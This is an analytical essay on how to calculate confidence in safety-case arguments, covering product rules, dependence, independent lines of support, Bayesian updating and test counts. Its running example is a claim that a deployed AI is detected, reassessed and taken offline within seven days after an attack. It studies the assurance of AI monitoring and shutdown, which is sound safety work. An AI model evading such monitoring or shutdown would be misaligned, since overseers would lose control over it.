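Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that removing any branch of an argument raises the calculated confidence. They reply that, unless the branch was redundant, the step above it can no longer be deductive, so the developers must repair the argument and reassess their confidence in it. This is a fair answer as long as someone rechecks soundness after every change. The calculation doesn't show whether the argument is still sound, and a claim that nobody thought to include doesn't lower the calculated confidence.

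### Numbers that contradict each other

Assessors can test for this kind of error. Suppose they are 97% confident in a claim and split it into three independent parts that are together equivalent to it. The parts must multiply to 97%, so if they are equal, each is

0.97^(1/3) = 98.99%

If the assessors instead give each part 95%, the product is 85.7%, so their estimates are inconsistent. Either 97% was too high or 95% was too low. The calculation shows that the extra doubt came from their own estimates, but not which estimate is wrong.

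For example, if a pump has a 95% chance of running for a year without failing, its chance of getting through each month, given that it got through the earlier ones, must average about 99.6%. Counting in months doesn't make the pump less reliable, but an engineer who assigned 95% to every month, because that seemed high enough for a good pump, would get 54% for the year.

The test doesn't require the parts to be independent. If a claim with a probability of 97% has three equally probable parts, the probability of each part can be anywhere from 97%, if they always fail together, to 99%, if no two can fail together.

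Anyone who is 95% confident in the seven-day claim, and regards the seven parts as independent and together equivalent to it, is already committed to 99.3% for an average part. Dividing the claim therefore requires no extra confidence. If the assessors then look at the parts and can't honestly give such high numbers, their 95% was probably too high.

The test requires the parts to be equivalent to the main claim, meaning that each part is necessary and together they are sufficient. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how far to trust the work of AI agents, explicitly requires this. For a coding agent fixing a bug, it splits the main claim into "the reported bug has been resolved" and "no new defects were introduced". In safety cases, the logical relationship between a claim and its parts is often less clear. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative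 confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) notes that experts usually have to judge what that relationship is.

If some parts of the argument aren't necessary, the claim can have a probability of 97% even though the probabilities of its parts multiply to 85.7%. Bloomfield and Rushby give this as one reason why modern aircraft are so safe even though calculations of this kind produce low confidence in them. Flight software reads its sensors many times a second, so a small fault tends to affect only a few cycles before the controller corrects the effect, and redundant components often mask it. The aircraft can therefore be safe even if the claim that its software has no faults is false. They acknowledge exceptions, such as an Airbus A330 that had an in-flight upset because of a small defect. They also suggest that assessors have much less confidence in individual steps beforehand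 than later experience justifies.

Side-claims are another place where the necessity assumption matters. If the shutdown test did not resemble real conditions, the product rule counts the shutdown claim as false, although all that has really happened is that the evidence has become worthless. Hafver and colleagues mention a different formula, in which a false side-claim leaves the claim at 50%:

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B))

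Here A is the support from the evidence or subclaims and B is the side-claim. They advise against using the formula because they think its numbers would look more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. It is still a useful check on the product rule. Because it treats side-claims more leniently, it makes a weak case look much better, raising the result from 0.17 to 0.38 with the illustrative numbers for the seven-day example. But it hardly changes what a strong case requires. For a 95% conclusion, each of seven equal parts would need about 99.0% instead of 99.3%.

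### An adjustment for small steps

Bloomfield and Rushby have their own correction. They allow assessors to multiply the calculated confidence in a step by a factor f that reflects how well justified the step is:

P(claim) = f × P(subclaims and side-claim)

Bloomfield and Rushby's motivating example is the layer of low-level requirements that DO-178C adds at Levels A to C. Arguing from the code through this layer takes more steps and more evidence than the single step allowed at Level D. The longer argument should give more confidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby say it does, because there are stronger theories and methods for verifying each smaller step.

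Often no special factor f is needed. If assessors have 90% confidence in a single large step and 98% in each of the two smaller steps that replace it, the product rule gives 96% for the two-step argument. Splitting a step therefore raises overall confidence if confidence in each smaller step is high enough. Bloomfield and Rushby intend f for cases where assessors accept every step as deductive but still find some justifications stronger than others.

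If the parts entail the claim, the claim is at least as probable as all the parts being true together, so f can't be less than 1. An assessor who wants a lower value must doubt the entailment, and by Assurance 2.0's own standards that doubt belongs in a side-claim. A value above 1 means that the claim may be true even if one of the parts is false, and it would be better for the safety case to explain how.

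Barrett and colleagues object that adjustments like this are "ad-hoc and subjective", which makes it hard to reproduce an assessment or compare it with another. They would like explicit procedures, limits on the size of an adjustment, or at least a written justification for each one. Getting from 90% to 95% takes a factor of 1.06, which an assessor might justify by listing a few known ways the claim could hold even if one part of the argument failed. Raising the illustrative seven-day result from 0.17 to 0.95 would take a combined factor of about 5.5, and the final figure would then depend more on the adjustment than on the evidence.

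### The multiple-stage fallacy

Forecasters have had a similar debate. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. A 50% chance of surviving each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and rationality, used the forecast as an example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

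Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in *Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). Yudkowsky's first complaint is that forecasters multiply the wrong probabilities. When they estimate the probability of a later stage, they should assume the candidate has passed every earlier one and update their beliefs accordingly. A candidate who has survived five stages is plainly stronger than he looked at the start. For instance, if the six probabilities were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, their product would be 14%.

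Another part of the problem is that people are reluctant to write down extreme probabilities. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that slightly underestimating each of many parts can greatly underestimate the whole, while the argument still looks convincing. Twenty parts that each deserve 99% give 82%, but an assessor who never goes above 95% will get 36%. The same post warns of the reverse error, overestimating the total when adding up many ways for a thing to happen. Twenty possible failures that each deserve 0.1% add up to 2%, but the total is 20% if nobody is willing to write less than 1%. A safety assessor who uses the sum-of-doubts rule can also make this mistake, because overstating the doubt about a claim means understating confidence in it.

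Critics of the label reply that the chain formula is a theorem and that breaking a problem into stages is a good way to think about it. They see the real errors as treating optional stages as required and failing to condition on earlier stages. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) goes further and argues that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers even with conditional probabilities, though its author is only 75% confident that the post is largely correct.

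The critics seem right about the formula, and Yudkowsky seems right about how people tend to use it. But the calculation for safety cases runs in the opposite direction from Silver's. Silver estimated probabilities for the stages and calculated the probability of the conclusion. Barrett and colleagues started with a 95% conclusion and calculated that the parts would need 99.3%, so their figure doesn't depend on anyone underestimating the parts. The charge of fallacy could still apply to their further opinion that such confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve for any of the claims in the example. Developers who have learned that people underrate the parts of long arguments may also use this as an excuse to assign 99.9% to every claim.

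### Does listing the parts change the judgement?

In 1994 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported experimental evidence that dividing a category into named parts, which they call "unpacking", generally increases the total probability people assign to it. In one study, people estimated how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. One group judged "natural causes" as a single category and gave an average of 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately and gave 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73% for the same set of deaths.

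The failure of the seven-day claim is a category of this kind, made up of seven named failures, so assessors who judge the failures one at a time will probably report more total doubt than if they judged the whole claim. In the study, the total rose by about a quarter. An increase of that size would raise a 5% doubt to 6.3%, which is far too little to explain why confidence falls from 95% to 48% when the claim is divided into seven parts, each held with 90% confidence. The effect may be larger for rare failures and longer lists, so this estimate is rough.

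More than nine in ten American deaths have natural causes, so the people who judged the parts separately came closer to the truth in this case. The study therefore also doesn't show that the undivided judgement is better. Naming heart disease reminds people of deaths they would otherwise overlook, and naming a failed night shift may similarly remind a safety engineer of failures they would otherwise overlook.

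Judging the whole case can also mislead, because a detailed story may seem more probable than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a well-known experiment in which people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most of them thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, although the first can't be more probable than the second. Bloomfield and Rushby defend these people by suggesting that they were judging how well the description supported each statement, and it does support the feminist half. But a safety case is also a detailed story with a lot of supporting evidence. If assessors judge that support when asked for a probability, their figure for the whole case will be too high, and working through the parts is one way to notice the error.

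## How dependence and independent lines of support change the requirement

The requirement of about 99.3% applies when any two parts of the seven-day example seldom or never fail together. If one underlying problem would make several parts false at once, assessors can be less confident in each part and still reach 95% overall. If several independent reasons support the same part, assessors can be less confident in each reason, because they would be wrong about that part only if all the reasons failed. A problem shared by those reasons would weaken their combined support, because it could make them all fail together.

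### Claims that fail together

Suppose the seven-day claim is true exactly when all seven parts are true. With p for confidence and d for doubt, Fréchet's two limits are then

1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₇) ≤ P(all seven parts are true) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, p₇

The probability that every part is true has a lowest and a highest possible value. These limits form the Fréchet range, and either can be the true value. Suppose there are seven parts, each with 1% doubt. The probability that all seven are true is 99% if the parts can only fail all at once, and 93% if no two can fail together. Independence gives 93.2%, which is almost at the bottom of the range.

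For a 95% conclusion with seven equally probable parts, each part needs a probability between 95%, if the doubts coincide completely, and 99.29%, if they never coincide. With 100 parts, the range is 95% to 99.95%.

So dependence can make the requirement only slightly stricter than the 99.27% that the product rule gives. Someone who wrongly assumes independence may require far too much confidence, but at most slightly too little.

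One reason to expect some overlap is the shared team and budget that made Barrett and colleagues doubt independence. An underfunded safety team could fail at monitoring, updating and shutdown alike. Suppose half of the doubt about each part comes from a common source like this, and the other half is specific to the part. The common half counts once instead of seven times, so the total doubt is at most

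d/2 + 7 × d/2 = 4d

Setting this equal to 5% gives d = 1.25%, so each part needs 98.75%. (If the specific doubts are independent of each other and of the common source, the answer is 98.73%.) The same calculation for other shares gives:

| Share of each doubt that has a common source | Needed in each of 7 parts | Needed in each of 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.29% | 99.95% |
| A quarter | 99.09% | 99.93% |
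| Half | 98.75% | 99.90% |
| Three quarters | 98.00% | 99.81% |
| Nine tenths | 96.88% | 99.54% |
| All | 95.00% | 95.00% |

A common source of doubt helps a large argument very little unless it accounts for nearly all of the doubt. If 100 parts share half of their doubt, the permitted doubt per part rises only from one in 2,000 to about one in 1,000.

Even in the seven-part case, dependence lowers the requirement less than it seems to. If everything depends on the safety team having enough money, the safety case should state that as a separate claim. The assessors then have to judge eight claims: that the team has enough money, and that each of the seven parts is true if it does. In the 98.75% case, each of the eight has a doubt of 0.625%, so each needs 99.375% confidence, slightly more than before. Overall confidence in each part is still only 98.75%, but justifying that figure requires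 near certainty about eight claims instead of seven.

Safeguards that share a budget don't necessarily fail together. If money spent on monitoring comes out of the money for shutdown drills, a developer that is bad at one may be good at the other.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their method

Barrett and colleagues used the two rules that Assurance 2.0 offered at the time. Bloomfield and Rushby dropped both as general methods in their December 2025 report, partly because confidence falls at every level and the result hardly depends on the argument's structure.

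Bloomfield and Rushby trace both problems to the way the old rules copied logic. When assessors judge soundness, they require every subclaim to be true, whatever the reason for having several. But developers may divide a claim to cover different circumstances or to address the same circumstance in different ways. In the second case, confidence should increase from the subclaims to the claim they support. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose the calculation according to the reason for the division. They still value the old rules as warning signs, because both are highly sensitive to a weak subclaim and to a large number of subclaims.

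In a version dated March 2026, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the new method as an additional tool and argue that it isn't affected by the counterexamples two NASA researchers found for other methods.

The method starts from what they call concerns. A concern is a specific scenario in which a claim would be false, and the assessors' doubt is the total probability of such scenarios. Each subclaim removes some concerns about the claim above it, and the calculation estimates how much they remove together:

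confidence in claim = k × h(confidence in subclaims) × confidence in side-claim

Here h is whichever rule suits the division, and k is Bloomfield and Rushby's optional adjustment factor, normally 1. With a single subclaim at 0.8, a side-claim at 0.9 and an adjustment factor of 0.95, the claim gets 0.684. For steps whose subclaims are connected in more complicated ways, they suggest a Bayesian network, a model in which assessors specify which probabilities depend on which.

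Bloomfield and Rushby then return to the seven-day example, where the change of method makes no difference. They call this kind of division cumulative, because each activity depends on the success of the previous one and all three have to succeed. The right formula is the exact one behind the product rule:

P(detection) × P(update | detection) × P(shutdown | detection and update)

The claims are already worded somewhat like this. Staff update the safety case within five days *of detecting* the attack, and the AI goes offline within one day *of* the top claim becoming false. So Bloomfield and Rushby treat the illustrative figures of 48%, 81% and 56% as the conditional probabilities in the formula, and multiply them to get 21.8%. Multiplying by 0.8 for the side-claim about delays gives 17%, as before. They conclude that the product is exact here.

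The requirement of about 99.3% therefore still holds in the example that prompted it, but it now means that each part needs that much confidence assuming the earlier parts are true. These figures already account for any shared causes. In the case where half of each doubt is shared, the first part would be at 98.75%, and the other six would have to average 99.36%, each given the parts before it.

The formula is exact, but the numbers put into it may not be. The claim about updating is conditional on somebody detecting the attack, but not on their detecting it within a day. A team that finds an attack within a day is probably better organised than one that takes longer, and so more likely to finish the update on time. For an exact figure, assessors have to assume the whole of the earlier claim, including the one-day limit, and nothing suggests that the invented 81% and 56% were chosen that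 way.

### Several reasons to believe one claim

Dependence among claims that must all be true offers limited relief. Independent lines of support offer much more. A line of support is an argument that could justify a claim on its own, and engineers often call it a leg. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, considered two lines for the same claim, each of which would prove the claim if its assumptions held. The claim can then be false only if both sets of assumptions are false. If the two failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, so

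doubt in the claim ≤ d₁ × d₂

Two independent lines of support at 77.6% each are enough for a 95% conclusion, because the chance that both fail is 0.224 × 0.224, or about 0.05. With three lines, 63.2% each is enough. If the same conclusion depended on three independent claims that all had to be true, each claim would need a probability of 98.3%.

Barrett and colleagues mention diverse arguments of this kind as a possible solution to the problem they raise. In the seven-day example, the three activities can't serve as lines of support for each other, since good monitoring is no use if nobody turns the AI off. But developers could look for a second line of support within each part. If each of the seven parts had two independent lines, each line would need only 91.5% confidence. With three, each would need 80.7%.

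Independent support also improves the illustrative numbers a lot. Suppose each of the three leaf claims had a second, independent line of support as strong as the existing one. Confidence would rise from 48% to 73% for detection, from 81% to 96% for updating and from 56% to 81% for the shutdown. With the 0.8 for delays included, overall confidence would rise from 17% to 45%. Answering both of the example's defeaters raised it only to 28%.

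Bloomfield and Rushby's example concerns unreachable code, such as debugging code that is disabled in normal use. Engineers worry about it because a fault might make it run. Testing gives 95% confidence that there is no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. The doubts of 5% and 10% multiply to 0.5%, so together the two methods give 99.5% confidence.

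The combined confidence depends on a side-claim that the two lines are diverse and independent enough. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by the confidence in this side-claim, so 90% confidence in it lowers the result to about 89.5%. Under their method, confidence in the conclusion cannot exceed confidence in the side-claim. A 99% conclusion from these two lines would require 99.5% confidence in the side-claim.

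In the seven-day example, giving every part a second line of support would therefore add seven side-claims about independence. If the developers allotted half of each part's permitted doubt to both lines failing and half to the side-claim being false, each line would need 94.0% and each side-claim 99.64%. The claims that must be nearly certain would then be about how arguments fail rather than about monitoring and shutdown, and they may well be harder to support with evidence.

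There is something odd about the 89.5%, however. Testing alone gave 95%, and a second favourable line has brought this down. The reason is that the multiplication counts the claim as false whenever the lines aren't independent. But if the side-claim is only about independence, its failure leaves the testing intact. Even if static analysis then added nothing, the assessors would have

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%

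On this calculation, a 99% conclusion needs only about 89% confidence in independence. The multiplication is right when the side-claim covers something both lines need, such as the claim that the engineers examined the version of the software they will ship. If that claim is false, both lines fail. Developers would do well to separate the two kinds of side-claim, since only the shared assumption has to be almost certain.

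Whether the doubts can be multiplied also depends on what the 95% and 90% measure. Multiplying makes sense if they are the chances that each line's assumptions hold. But an assessor's confidence after seeing some evidence includes her prior confidence, which should be counted only once. Suppose she was already 90% confident that there was no unreachable code. If she is still 90% confident after the static analysis, she has learned nothing from it, and adding it to the tests should leave her at 95%, with ten times the doubt implied by the 99.5% that multiplying gives. If she started at 50%, and the tests alone would raise her to 95% and the analysis alone to 90%, Bayes' theorem gives 99.4% for both together, close to the 99.5%, provided that the results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false.

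### Lines that share an assumption

Engineers used several lines of support long before anyone had a theory of how much they add. The safety case for the software that shuts down Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor had two lines, one about the quality of the design process and one about direct examination of the finished system. A British defence standard suggested combining logical proof with statistical testing. Sometimes the lines differ only in that two separate teams look at the same evidence.

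Bloomfield and Littlewood calculated how the benefit depends on the chance that both lines rest on false assumptions. Each line in their example gives 90% confidence if its assumptions hold, and the assessors are 90% confident that they do. If they count the claim as false when the assumptions fail, one line alone gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. For two lines, with r for the chance that both sets of assumptions are false, the formula comes to

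confidence in the claim ≥ 0.9 × (1 − r)

When r is 1%, as it would be under independence, confidence is 89.1%. When r is 5%, confidence is 85.5%, and when r is 10%, the second line adds nothing and confidence stays at 81%. The formula can't give more than 90%, because Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously assumed that two valid lines are no better than one. If two valid lines made the claim certain, confidence under independence would be 97.2%, but they think that assumption may be unrealistically optimistic.

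Replacing one of the statistical lines with a proof gives higher confidence, because a proof makes the claim certain if its assumptions hold. With 90% confidence in each set of assumptions, as before, the proof alone gives 90% confidence in the claim, and the proof and tests together give 98.1% if the two sets of assumptions are independent. If there is instead a 5% chance that both sets are false, the combined figure falls to 94.5%.

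Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that independence is believable. The tests assume that test conditions resemble real use, and the proof assumes that the formal specification captures what the engineers wanted. If the first assumption proved false, you would probably trust the second less, because the engineers evidently didn't understand their system as well as they thought. Developers could try to choose lines of support whose weaknesses are unlikely to coincide. This might even work better than independence, but they would have to rely on weaker assumptions and would probably need more evidence in each line to compensate.

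*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) presents a fuller model of testing and proof, applied to the claim that a safety system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The first line of support is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, as judged by an "oracle" (the means of deciding whether each output is correct). The second is a successful check of the system against its specification. The specification and the oracle may both be wrong, often for the same reason, because engineers tend to derive one from the other.

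Under one set of assumptions, each line of support alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a worthwhile reduction, but multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%. In another example, the assessors are 80% confident in the specification and 80% in the oracle, with a 10% chance that both are wrong instead of the 4% that independence would give. Verification alone leaves a doubt of 12%, testing alone leaves 7.4%, and both together leave 6.2%. A developer who multiplied the doubts would report 99.1% confidence, while the model gives 93.8%.

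Littlewood and Wright also found that a second line of support can lower confidence. In one example, confidence in the claim starts at 80.0%. Successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure, on their own, raise it to 99.96%. But with both results, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the successful verification to the test results increases doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%.

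This happens because passing the verification is evidence that the specification is wrong. In this model, a system always passes when checked against a wrong specification, but hardly ever passes against a correct one unless it is perfect, and the assessors give perfection only about a 1% chance. A pass is therefore more than a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong. The probability of a wrong specification rises from 0.04% after the tests to 3.7% after the verification, and a wrong specification makes an unreliable system and a faulty oracle much more likely.

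Few real assessors would hold exactly these beliefs. Littlewood and Wright point out that the example requires near certainty that the specification is correct, and that their cautious assumption about wrong specifications may exaggerate the effect. They leave open whether the effect would occur with real experts and systems. They also looked for the opposite case, in which successful testing lowers the confidence that verification gave, and found none. They proved that this can't happen in their model when the claim is that the system never fails.

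Two arguments together can support a claim less well than the better one would alone, because evidence for one can change what you think of the other. By contrast, if either of two shutdown devices can stop a reactor, the pair is at least as reliable as the better device. This difference gives AI developers a reason to distinguish a second safeguard from a second argument about the same safeguard. An automatic cut-off that works when managers hesitate makes the system itself safer, whereas a second report on how managers behave only changes what assessors believe about them. Even so, the claim that the cut-off and the managers won't fail together needs separate support.

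### Averages over different situations

Another of Bloomfield and Rushby's rules also avoids the need for near certainty, and it is easier to misuse. It applies when subclaims cover separate situations, such as different hazards. In their example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another hazard alone and 10% from everything else, including both hazards together. Confidence in the three subclaims is 90%, 95% and 80%. The rule takes a weighted average:

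0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5%

A side-claim, held at 99%, that the three situations cover every case without overlapping lowers this to 89.6%. If every subclaim were at 95%, the average would also be 95% however many situations there were, so a larger argument would not need more confidence in each subclaim.

The weighted average is correct if exactly one of the situations will arise, the claim is only that the system will cope with it, and each weight is the chance of that situation arising. The system has a 60% chance of facing the first hazard alone and a 90% chance of coping with it, so that case adds 54 percentage points to the probability of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow the weights to be shares of the risk. If those shares take severity into account, the average is no longer the probability of the claim.

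If all three subclaims have to be true, the conclusion can't be more probable than the weakest of them, which is at 80%. The average, 90.5%, is therefore too high by at least ten percentage points. The probability that all three are true is between 65% and 80% whatever the dependence between them (the Fréchet range), and 68.4% if they are independent.

Bloomfield and Rushby can reply that their 80% is the chance that things go well if the subclaim's own situation arises, not the probability that the subclaim is true in general. This definition is coherent, but to judge soundness, Assurance 2.0 treats the same subclaims as premises that must all be true. An assessor who has just accepted them on that basis may give the probability that each is true, and it would then be wrong to average those probabilities.

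The wording of the top claim usually determines whether probabilities can be averaged across hazards. An average can support "the system will cope with the next hazard" but not "the system copes with every hazard on the list". Safety claims about AI are often of the second kind, as in the seven-day example, where monitoring has to detect *every* new kind of attack. A widely used AI system will also meet many situations in a year. If it met five hazards, each with an independent 90.5% chance of a good outcome, the chance that all five went well would be 61%.

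### Seven results from three numbers

To compare the rules, Bloomfield and Rushby applied them to three subclaims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the calculation with conditional probabilities, they also assumed 0.89 for the second subclaim given the first and 0.95 for the third given the first two. The last column below adds the confidence that each of three equally certain subclaims would need for 95% confidence in the conclusion.

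| Rule | When it is appropriate | Result | Needed in each for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | All must be true, and their connection is unknown | 0.55 | 98.33% |
| Product | All must be true, and they are independent | 0.612 | 98.30% |
| Conditional chain | All must be true, and assessors judge each given the earlier ones | 0.761 | 98.30%, given the earlier ones |
| Simple average | One of three equally likely situations will arise | 0.85 | 95% |
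| Weighted average | One of three situations will arise, with chances of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.865 | 95% |
| Highest confidence | Any one is enough, but the weaker lines may add nothing | 0.9 | 95% |
| Product of doubts | Any one is enough, and they are independent | 0.997 | 63.2% |

(In the formula for the weighted average, Bloomfield and Rushby print the last two confidences in the wrong order, which would give 0.86. Their 0.865 is correct for the order used here.)

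With the same three starting numbers, the doubt about the conclusion ranges from 45% to 0.3%, a factor of 150. A developer who wants a high figure could gain far more by reclassifying a step than by collecting evidence. If three independent claims must all be true, but the developer presents them as independent lines of support, the reported confidence rises from 61% to 99.7%, even if the developer reports each individual number honestly.

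If all three claims must be true, the Fréchet range puts the answer between 0.55 and 0.8, which rules out the last four rows of the table. A reviewer can check whether all three are needed by supposing that one is false and seeing whether the others would still justify the conclusion. For example, tests still provide some evidence if static analysis turns out to be worthless, but even excellent monitoring won't take the AI offline within seven days if the shutdown fails.

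When nobody knows how the subclaims are connected, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying several possibilities and investigating further if the differences matter. For two lines of support at 49% each, multiplying the doubts gives 74% confidence, but the correct figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they remove the same concerns, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones. Overlap also raises the confidence each line needs. If half of the doubt about each of two lines has a common source, each needs about 90.5% for a 95% conclusion, instead of the 77.6% needed if the doubts were independent. Adding more lines with the same shared half never brings the requirement below 90%, because below that level the shared doubt alone would exceed 5%.

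## How much certainty evidence and testing can give a single claim

Without a second line of support, each part of the seven-day example still needs about 99.3% confidence. Whether evidence can justify that much depends on how confident the assessors were beforehand and how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Bayes' theorem combines the two, most simply in terms of odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% means odds of 1, 90% means odds of 9 and 99.3% means odds of about 142. For a claim C and evidence E,

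odds after E = odds before E × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Assessors who start undecided, at 50%, need a ratio of about 142 to reach 99.3%. If they start at 90%, they need only about 16.

| Confidence before the evidence | Likelihood ratio needed for 99.3% | Highest chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,277 | 0.08% |
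| 50% | 142 | 0.7% |
| 90% | 16 | 6.3% |
| 95% | 7.5 | 13% |
| 99% | 1.4 | 70% |

The last column assumes that the evidence is certain to appear if the claim is true. Suppose the assessors think there is a 50% chance that the AI would go offline within a day, and the developers then run a successful shutdown drill. The drill justifies 99.3% confidence only if a company that would fail in a real emergency would pass such a drill no more than about once in 142 attempts.

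Developers can also reach a likelihood ratio of 142 by combining weaker pieces of evidence, because their ratios multiply if the pieces are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. Four pieces with a ratio of 3 each would raise the confidence of assessors who start at 50% to 98.8%, and a fifth would raise it to 99.6%.

### Separating new evidence from prior belief

Keynes's measure, the logarithm of the ratio of confidence after the evidence to confidence before it, works poorly near certainty. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so if an assessor starts at 50%, no evidence can score more than 0.30. Moving from 50% to 90% scores 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider lukewarm even though it is close to the maximum.

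They suggest following up a lukewarm score with other measures, including one that I. J. Good and Alan Turing used for code-breaking in the Second World War. Good's measure is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio:

log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

It has no ceiling, and it distinguishes cases that Keynes's measure barely separates (logarithms are to base 10):

| Confidence before and after | Keynes | Good |
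|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 50% to 99.3% | 0.30 | 2.15 |
| 90% to 99.3% | 0.04 | 1.20 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.004 | 1.00 |

To use Good's measure, assessors must also estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, which they might otherwise never consider. But a high score doesn't mean the claim is probable. A likelihood ratio of 142 scores 2.15 however probable the claim was beforehand, and it would raise a claim's probability from 0.1% to only 12%.

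Bloomfield and Rushby also show that a second piece of evidence adds most when assessors would expect it if the claim were true, but would not have expected it from the first piece alone. Another success after a long run of successful tests therefore adds little. The same reasoning limits how much any single test can add. If assessors are 90% confident in a claim and 95% sure that a test will succeed, its success can raise their confidence to at most 0.90 / 0.95 = 94.7%. To get from 90% to 99.3% in one step, they need a test that they think has at least a 9% chance of failing.

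Barrett and colleagues apply the idea to detecting new attacks. A developer could automatically analyse dark-web chat groups and also use the intelligence that companies' security teams share. The shared intelligence is valuable to the extent that it covers attacks missing from the chat groups.

### A network for software testing

A claim may have a high probability after testing even if the tests raised that probability very little. Bloomfield and Rushby built a small Bayesian network for the claim that some software is correct, in which the specification has a 99% chance of being correct. The software has a 99% chance of being correct if the specification is correct, and a 50% chance if it isn't. The test oracle, which decides whether each output is right, is also much more likely to be correct if the specification is.

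The reported probability of passing the tests is 98.53% for correct software and 33.07% for incorrect software. Once the software has passed, the probability that it is correct is 99.49%, which is above 99.3%.

But the likelihood ratio is only 98.53 / 33.07, or about 3. The result is high because the starting assumptions make the software 98.5% likely to be correct before testing (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5). From a starting point of 50%, the same tests would give about 75%. With those assumptions, even software that fails the tests is 59% likely to be correct.

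Bloomfield and Rushby call the tests' evidential weight rather poor and attribute part of the problem to the oracle. In a second version, they start testing only if the specification is judged easy to test, which makes a good oracle more likely. Correct software then passes 99.45% of the time and incorrect software 13.33%, so the ratio of the two rates rises to about 7.5.

Bloomfield and Rushby say their illustrative inputs were "plucked from the air". Their calculation also seems to contain a slip. With their printed table of test outcomes, incorrect software would pass about 14% of the time in the first version, not 33%. Their results fit if incorrect software gets past a faulty oracle 86% of the time, but the table has 30%. With the table's figures, the ratio is about 7 and the tests would raise an undecided assessor's confidence to 88%, which is better than 75% but still far from 99.3%.

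### Counting tests without a failure

For repeated tests, simple arithmetic gives the chance that a bad system passes. If a system fails on each input with probability p, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n inputs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, starts from the formula for how many tests without a failure are needed to rule out a given failure rate. A system that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing 299 tests in a row, so 299 straight passes rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at 95% statistical confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.3% takes 494. As a rule of thumb, the number of tests needed is about three divided by the failure rate for 95% confidence, and about five divided by it for 99.3%.

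The 95% statistical confidence means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 tests at most 5% of the time. The probability that the claim is true also depends on how common such systems were to begin with. Suppose a system is either good, failing once in 10,000 uses, or bad, failing once in 100. A good one passes 299 tests 97% of the time and a bad one 5% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is about 20. An assessor who thought the system 10% likely to be good before testing should be 69% confident after it passes. Starting at 50% leads to 95%, and starting at 90% leads to 99.4%.

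Bayesian and classical confidence are easy to confuse because they sometimes agree. If assessors start by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after 298 successes and no failures there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that Bayesian and classical methods generally agree to within an order of magnitude unless the prior beliefs are very strong.

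The claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time is also different from the claim that it will work on the next occasion. With the same even-handed prior, the probability of success next time, after n successes in n attempts, is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Littlewood and Strigini use this formula to ask how far to trust a development method that has always worked before. Applied to the shutdown, it gives a 67% probability that the next one will succeed after one successful drill, and 92% after ten. Reaching 99.3% would take 141 successful drills in a row, which is a lot, but a determined company could do it.

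### When tests differ from real use

These calculations assume that the tests are like a random sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is specific to the environment it runs in, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure from one environment to another. A drill on a quiet Tuesday with advance warning differs from an emergency in ways that matter, so after 141 such drills the company would mainly know how well it performs under those drill conditions.

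Trials may also not be independent. If the same staff run every drill in the same week, 141 successes provide much less evidence than 141 independent successes would. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that when outcomes may be correlated, an assessor who always takes the most pessimistic view the evidence allows can even become less confident as successes accumulate, because a long run of successes could also come from a system that is not quite good enough.

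Records of real use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but they may leave out important details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger, and a log that records only "failure" doesn't distinguish the two. They find that such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use it cautiously.

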